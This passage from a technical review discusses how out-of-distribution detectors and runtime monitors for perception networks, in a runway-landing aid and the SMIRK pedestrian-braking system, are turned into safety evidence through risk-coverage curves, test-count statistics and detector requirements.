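This monitor helps a safety argument because people can examine why it raises an alarm. A reviewer can look at pictures that activate each of the 34 features and challenge any feature that seems irrelevant to runways. An alarm also shows which expected features were missing, which a Mahalanobis distance does not. The team can state the requirement in words, as "reject the prediction unless enough runway structure is present", though somebody still has to decide which features a runway must activate. The analysis is also useful before flight, because it can show that a network relies mainly on style features, which would make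 it a poor candidate for approval.

### What the artificial test leaves open

The test measures whether the monitor can distinguish a crop around a runway from a crop that misses the runway's corners. Many of the crops that miss the corners probably show fields or buildings. In service, the cropping stage is more likely to mistakenly select something that resembles a runway, such as a taxiway or a straight road, which would be harder to reject. The test also did not use fog, sensor noise or closed runways to define the rejected group.

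The test labels also don't depend on whether the predicted corners were right. Some normal crops gave large errors, but the test still scores the monitor as correct when it accepts them. The AUROC of 0.96 therefore doesn't show how many dangerous position errors the monitor would catch, and it can't be compared with the safety gains in the runway experiment.

Other choices also favoured the monitor. It learned from examples of the same artificial failure it later had to detect. The team also fitted the 512 features on the test pictures, so the crops used for the final score were not entirely new to the system. The landing network, however, had not trained on them.

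The design can also miss hazards. The digger on the runway may activate a feature of its own, but no feature can lower p, so the digger can cause an alarm only indirectly, by hiding markings or by taking one of the eight places from a runway feature. The monitor also gives most weight to the patches the network uses. If the network relies mainly on a taxiway whose edges activate runway features, the monitor probably won't raise an alarm, resulting in a common-cause failure.

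Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting depends on the four image sources. If all four show clear skies, a feature for clear sky would count as content. They also list stability across retraining as future work. In his earlier thesis, Valentin described a stricter test of the separation, in which the network fails if style can be predicted from its content features. A landing team could apply this test by trying to identify an image's source from its content features alone.

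### Easy to justify or close to the error

The table compares the reading points on the five criteria. The answers often depend on the method as well as on where it reads.

| Criterion | Input | Layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement in engineering terms | Yes for flight limits, partly for image statistics, no for autoencoders | Mostly no; partly with interpretable features | Yes for geometry and timing, no for confidence or energy |
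| Independence from the network | Good with other sensors, partial with the same camera or training data | Poor | Poor, unless the check uses outside information |
| Verification | Review for rules and statistics | Review of the comparisons; proofs about small changes | Review for rules; proofs about small changes |
| Timing | Can act before the network | Can act once the layer has run | Acts after the network |
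| Rebuilding after retraining | Not for flight limits; for learned ranges only if the data change | Every time | For score thresholds, but not for geometric rules |

Limits on flight data are the easiest to certify on every criterion, but they cannot detect errors the network makes within those limits. On clean pictures in the runway experiment, the box monitor did much better than random rejection, but it is harder to justify than the flight limits and image statistics, which did not. A certifier could therefore have good reasons to approve a simple check but little evidence that it reduces the network's errors.

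The simple check is still useful, because the network's test results apply only in the conditions tested. A roll limit supports the claim that the aircraft relies on the network only within the tested range of angles. A layer-reading or output-reading detector can support a separate claim that the system catches some of the remaining errors. If a reviewer rejects the second claim, the first is still valid, provided that the learned detector can't cancel an alarm from the simple one.

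Combining detectors adds false alarms, and each detector needs its own threshold, tests and maintenance. Practitioners in the interview study also said they have to show that a less critical model can't interfere with a safety-critical monitor, which complicates the design. This is probably harder to show when the monitor reads the model's memory.

Combining monitors can also fail to help. Under medium frosted blur, the input and box monitors of Dario and colleagues together rejected a third of the pictures, but the error rate among the accepted pictures rose from 38.6% to about 41%. The team concludes that its monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

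Multiplying the detectors' miss rates in the safety argument is also valid only if their failures are independent. Two detectors that each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if they failed independently. If both rely on the same activations, they may miss mostly the same errors, and their combined miss rate could be close to 30%.

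## How is a detector's performance turned into safety evidence?

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case that includes an OOD detector. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 pieces of evidence, from requirements to a log of known errors. They limited the operational design domain to a single-lane country road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

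### A detector that checks what the network has found

If the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera picture to a YOLOv5 network trained to find pedestrians. If the network draws a box, software resizes the box's contents to a standard shape and passes them to an autoencoder, which raises an alarm if it reconstructs them badly. A few simple rules then check for impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If neither the autoencoder nor the rules find a problem, the car brakes.

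The autoencoder receives only the pixels inside the box that the network predicts. The team had first given it the whole image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object on the road hardly changed its score, for the same reason that averaging hides the digger on the runway. Cropping to the box made such objects detectable but removed the rest of the scene from the autoencoder's input.

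The team identified two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It can also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver has no chance to counteract this. To address ghost braking, the autoencoder is required to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

The autoencoder can't help with missed pedestrians, because it runs only when the network draws a box and its alarm can only stop the car from braking. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan for SMIRK, in which the detector was meant to reduce the danger from missed pedestrians by asking the driver to take over when a picture looked highly anomalous. That task needs a detector that runs whether or not the network has found anybody.

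### A requirement met at a price

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on people and objects that the developers had not used. The table gives their results for pictures with the person or object within 80 metres, or within 50 metres where noted.

| Measure | Network alone | With the autoencoder | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 (0.21% of pictures) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
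| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 | None stated |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% or 3% |

The network alone had too many false detections, so the claim about ghost braking depends on the autoencoder. The autoencoder removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, nine for every false one removed. All 2,762 were within 50 metres, where there is least time to brake.

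The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the table of results uses 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the network meets the written 1% limit only without the autoencoder.

The test pictures contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 detections that the autoencoder rejected, or 92%. The autoencoder presumably treated his work clothes as an anomaly, because the development pictures showed only people in casual and office clothes. In the developers' own tests, on a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual, the autoencoder had rejected only 20 correct detections while removing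 431 false ones. A safety case based on those tests alone would have looked much better, but it would have omitted the system's tendency to ignore road workers.

### From a required error rate to a threshold

The team set SMIRK's threshold so that the autoencoder rejected about as many validation pictures as there were outliers among them. A safety engineer would rather start from the error rate the system can tolerate, and a risk-coverage curve makes this possible. Coverage is the share of cases the detector accepts, and risk is the share of errors among those accepted cases, whereas the residual hazard used for the runway monitors is a share of all cases. As the detector becomes stricter, coverage falls, and risk should fall too.

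The table shows four points on an invented curve for 1,000 landing frames.

| Highest score accepted | Frames accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 850 | 119 | 85% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 48 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 300 | 15 | 30% | 5% |

Suppose the safety case allows a risk of 10% and the landing system needs at least half the frames. A limit of 0.6 satisfies both requirements. If the allowed risk were 5%, the detector would have to reject 70% of the frames, so the team would need a better detector or network.

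Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, drew such curves for three networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or person. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of pictures mostly from German cities. The detector used each network's output to measure how far each pixel's class probabilities were from the usual ones for the predicted class (a Mahalanobis distance). The team assumed that coverage had to be at least 50% and risk at most 15%, where risk is one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas. The table shows the strongest and weakest networks on data outside the training set.

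| Test pictures | Risk before rejection, strongest network | Coverage at 15% risk, strongest network | Coverage at 15% risk, weakest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 19% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% | 46.4% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 31% | 42.7% | 0.01% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

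On the images from Karlsruhe, rejecting 6.5% of the pixels reduced the strongest network's risk from 25% to 15%. On the American images, reaching 15% meant rejecting almost every pixel, and even 50% coverage would have meant accepting a risk of 28.6%. Differences in cameras and labelling rules explain some of this gap. A2D2, for example, splits some classes more finely, so some of the "errors" may only be differences in class names.

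These figures are also a best case, because the team varied the threshold separately for each picture. They set it between that picture's lowest and highest distance, which they say is infeasible on the road. For one network, the risk curves rose on several datasets as the detector became stricter, because the detector was removing correct pixels faster than wrong ones. Anyone using such a curve as evidence should therefore check its whole shape before assuming that a stricter threshold is safer.

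### How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose a team wants to show that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases it should reject. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, the team needs this chance to be at most 5% when p = 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one case in 1,000, the team needs at least 2,995 tests without a miss. If it plans for one miss, it needs about 4,700 tests, and for two about 6,300. A good detector can still fail, since one that truly misses one case in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a miss.

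Only cases that the detector should reject count towards the 3,000. If the detector is meant to catch a network's errors and the network is wrong on one frame in 1,000, the team needs about three million frames to find 3,000 errors.

The SMIRK team ran 13 simulated scenarios with a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a collision course, and repeated each with slightly altered parameters. SMIRK never braked for a shape in these 26 runs. The runs were not independent random samples, but even if they had been, the same calculation would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of ghost braking is below 11%.

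Aviation targets are far stricter. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using Hoeffding's inequality (see the section on aviation) to calculate in advance how many samples a certificate needs, and gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence as its example. Bringing the added term in that inequality down to 10⁻⁹ would take ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At 30 frames a second, that is more than two billion years of video. The calculation for tests without a failure gives 4.6 billion samples, or about five years of video, but only if every frame is an independent test. Neither amount of testing is practical for a detector alone, so at this level the safety case has to get most of its confidence from the design of the whole system, including its backups.

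### Why a second of video is not thirty tests

False alarms are easier to measure than missed detections because normal frames are plentiful, but their rate must be very low. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be excellent on a benchmark, means 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. To have only one an hour, the detector would need a rate below 0.001%.

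One remedy is to react only to several alarms in a row. The table is for a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm on 1% of normal frames and 80% of OOD frames, independently for each frame. An OOD event counts as missed if it ends before the required number of consecutive alarms occurs.

| Rule | False alarms an hour | Missed events lasting 3 frames | Missed events lasting 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
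| One alarm | 1,080 | 0.8% | Almost none |
| Two in a row | 11 | 23% | 0.2% |
| Three in a row | 0.1 | 49% | 4% |

On these assumptions, requiring three alarms reduces false alarms from an unusable rate to about one every nine hours. It also delays detection by at least two frames and causes the detector to miss many more short events, such as a person stepping out from behind a van.

Frames are not independent, however. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft moves about 2.3 metres between frames, and the runway, the light and any dirt on the lens stay the same. A shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose that after each false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of another. The 1,080 false alarms an hour then come in about 108 runs, averaging ten frames each. About 81% of these runs last at least three frames, so the rule lets through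 87 false alarms an hour instead of 0.1.

Misses also come in runs. A detector that can't recognise a certain kind of object may miss it in every frame, so waiting for more frames doesn't help. In SMIRK's tests with the autoencoder, about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres went undetected in any one frame. If these misses had been independent, only 0.37% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, which is six times as high and about what long runs of misses would produce.

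SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, rather than requiring the same result in several frames in a row. This suits the requirement on ghost braking, because if SMIRK made a new decision for each frame, wrongly accepting a cone once would be enough to cause braking. But if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a construction worker even once, SMIRK will not brake for him at all.

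Correlation between frames also reduces the effective size of a test set. Suppose a team has 3,000 OOD frames, 300 from each of ten approaches. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same approach. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent tests. If the detector misses none of them, the team can claim a miss rate below roughly 14%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would support. The team would learn more from one frame on each of 3,000 approaches. Counting by approach or by journey is therefore safest, and it also suits the claim better because passengers care about whether the landing goes wrong.

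### Requirements for the checker

In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) object to how researchers evaluate detectors. Their main example is expected calibration error, which compares a network's stated confidence with how often it is right. A network that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still wrong on 30% of its inputs. A good score therefore doesn't support a claim that errors are rare, and trying to improve it can lead to unnecessary engineering.

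They also point out that the detector is a checker, and engineers normally build a checker to a higher standard than the component it checks, as in safety monitoring under DO-178C. Many OOD detectors are themselves learned, so the team thinks these detectors need more rigour than the networks they monitor and should not rely on the same loose definition of data that "differ significantly" from the training set.

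Their proposal starts from requirements. Two apply to the whole system: an answer of "uncertain" counts as correct, and when the system does commit itself, its error rate must stay below a stated limit. Two others apply to the detector:

- Every input that the detector accepts must lie inside the operational design domain.
- Every input that the detector accepts must be one on which the network is certain.

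A team can check these two requirements separately, and a detector doesn't have to measure uncertainty. It may be enough to show that the network's error rate on accepted inputs, which is one point on a risk-coverage curve, is below the limit. Cheng and colleagues consider formal proof difficult here and suggest combining the results of hypothesis tests like the one above into an overall level of confidence.

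The network's own confidence can't be used to test its certainty, because the network may be overconfident. One suggested test is to change a labelled input slightly many times and check whether the network stays correct. Another suggestion is to define the domain by features that can be analysed, such as weather and the appearance of pedestrians, so that a detector is able to recognise it. If the domain were the city of Munich, a learned detector would be unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of other German cities, though a check of the car's position against a map would do so at once.

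Both detector requirements limit only what the detector accepts. That suits a system that is safe when it ignores the network, such as a landing aid with a working backup, but not SMIRK, where rejecting a real pedestrian is the dangerous mistake. The autoencoder could reject every construction worker and still satisfy both requirements. A team building such a system has to also limit how many inputs inside the domain the detector rejects, and state that limit separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a high rejection rate for one group.

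Later work suggests that quantified evidence is still unusual. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, without a measure of confidence in the probability of failure. The paper adds that the context can also be uncertain, such as whether it counts as raining. This makes the first detector requirement harder to test, because it is unclear whether a picture of light drizzle lies inside a domain that excludes rain. The second requirement has to cover the gaps inside the domain that Hodge and colleagues describe, such as the traffic sign that the network failed to learn, because a detector could detect every input outside the domain and still miss all of these gaps.

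### No test set contains every unknown

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the detector will receive in operation, and this assumption matters more than the number of tests. Statisticians normally ensure this by sampling at random from the population of interest, which is impossible for situations that nobody has foreseen.

The choice of OOD data can change a result completely. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested detectors on three kinds of OOD images. The table gives ODIN's AUROC on three of the networks.

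| Network | Other small photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.055 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.874 | 0.972 | 0.955 |
| WRN-28 | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.998 |

With VGG16, ODIN ranked nearly all the noise pictures as more normal than the photographs the network had trained on. A team would have missed this if it had tested only on photographs and house numbers, or if it had tested noise only on the other two networks.

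Test sets can also contain mistakes. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues note that their normal and foreign collections overlap, so no detector could separate them fully. Their method, described in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), depends less on AUROC. It mixes foreign pictures into the normal test set, counts every answer on a foreign picture as an error, and measures how much the detector must reject before accuracy returns to its original level. This relates the detector to the network's task, but the result still depends on which foreign pictures the team mixed in.

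The SMIRK team used cylinders as foreign objects during development, cones and spheres in internal tests, and cubes and pyramids in the final tests. This split tests whether the detector can handle shapes that its developers had not used, which gives better evidence than testing it on new pictures of cylinders. But a cube is a poor substitute for a deer or a pushchair. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it, and that how to specify such negative examples remains an open question.

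A small gap in the test data can hide most of a detector's misses. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of cases of the kinds in its test set, but one in 20 cases in service is of a new kind that it always misses. Its real miss rate is then about 5.1%, and a million more tests of the old kinds would not reveal this.

Cheng and colleagues propose collecting the sample on the road. A manufacturer could first sell the camera system as driver assistance, record everything a fleet meets in a year, including conditions outside the intended domain, and then upgrade the cars to drive themselves within a narrower domain. The recordings contain unforeseen situations roughly as often as they occur, so the team can estimate the error rate among accepted inputs without defining what is unknown. This is probably the best method available for moderate targets. If diggers stand on one runway in 100,000, a team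 that has to show fewer than one error in 1,000 approaches can do so without recording a digger. For a target of one in ten million, diggers are common enough to matter, but the fleet may record too few of them to test how the system handles them.

Recordings can at least be used to estimate how much they leave out. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events recorded. The result approximates the share of future events that will be of kinds nobody has recorded yet. If a fleet has recorded 2,000 unusual events and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, that share is about 3%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely people sort the events into kinds.

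Conditions change, so Hodge and colleagues want the safety case to include evidence that the system will keep operating safely. The system logs any violation of its requirements that would invalidate the case, and the developers decide in advance how to respond to alarms. An alarm log doesn't include events the detector missed, so a team also has to review frames that the detector accepted, for example by checking the landing network's runway positions against a GPS recording after each flight.
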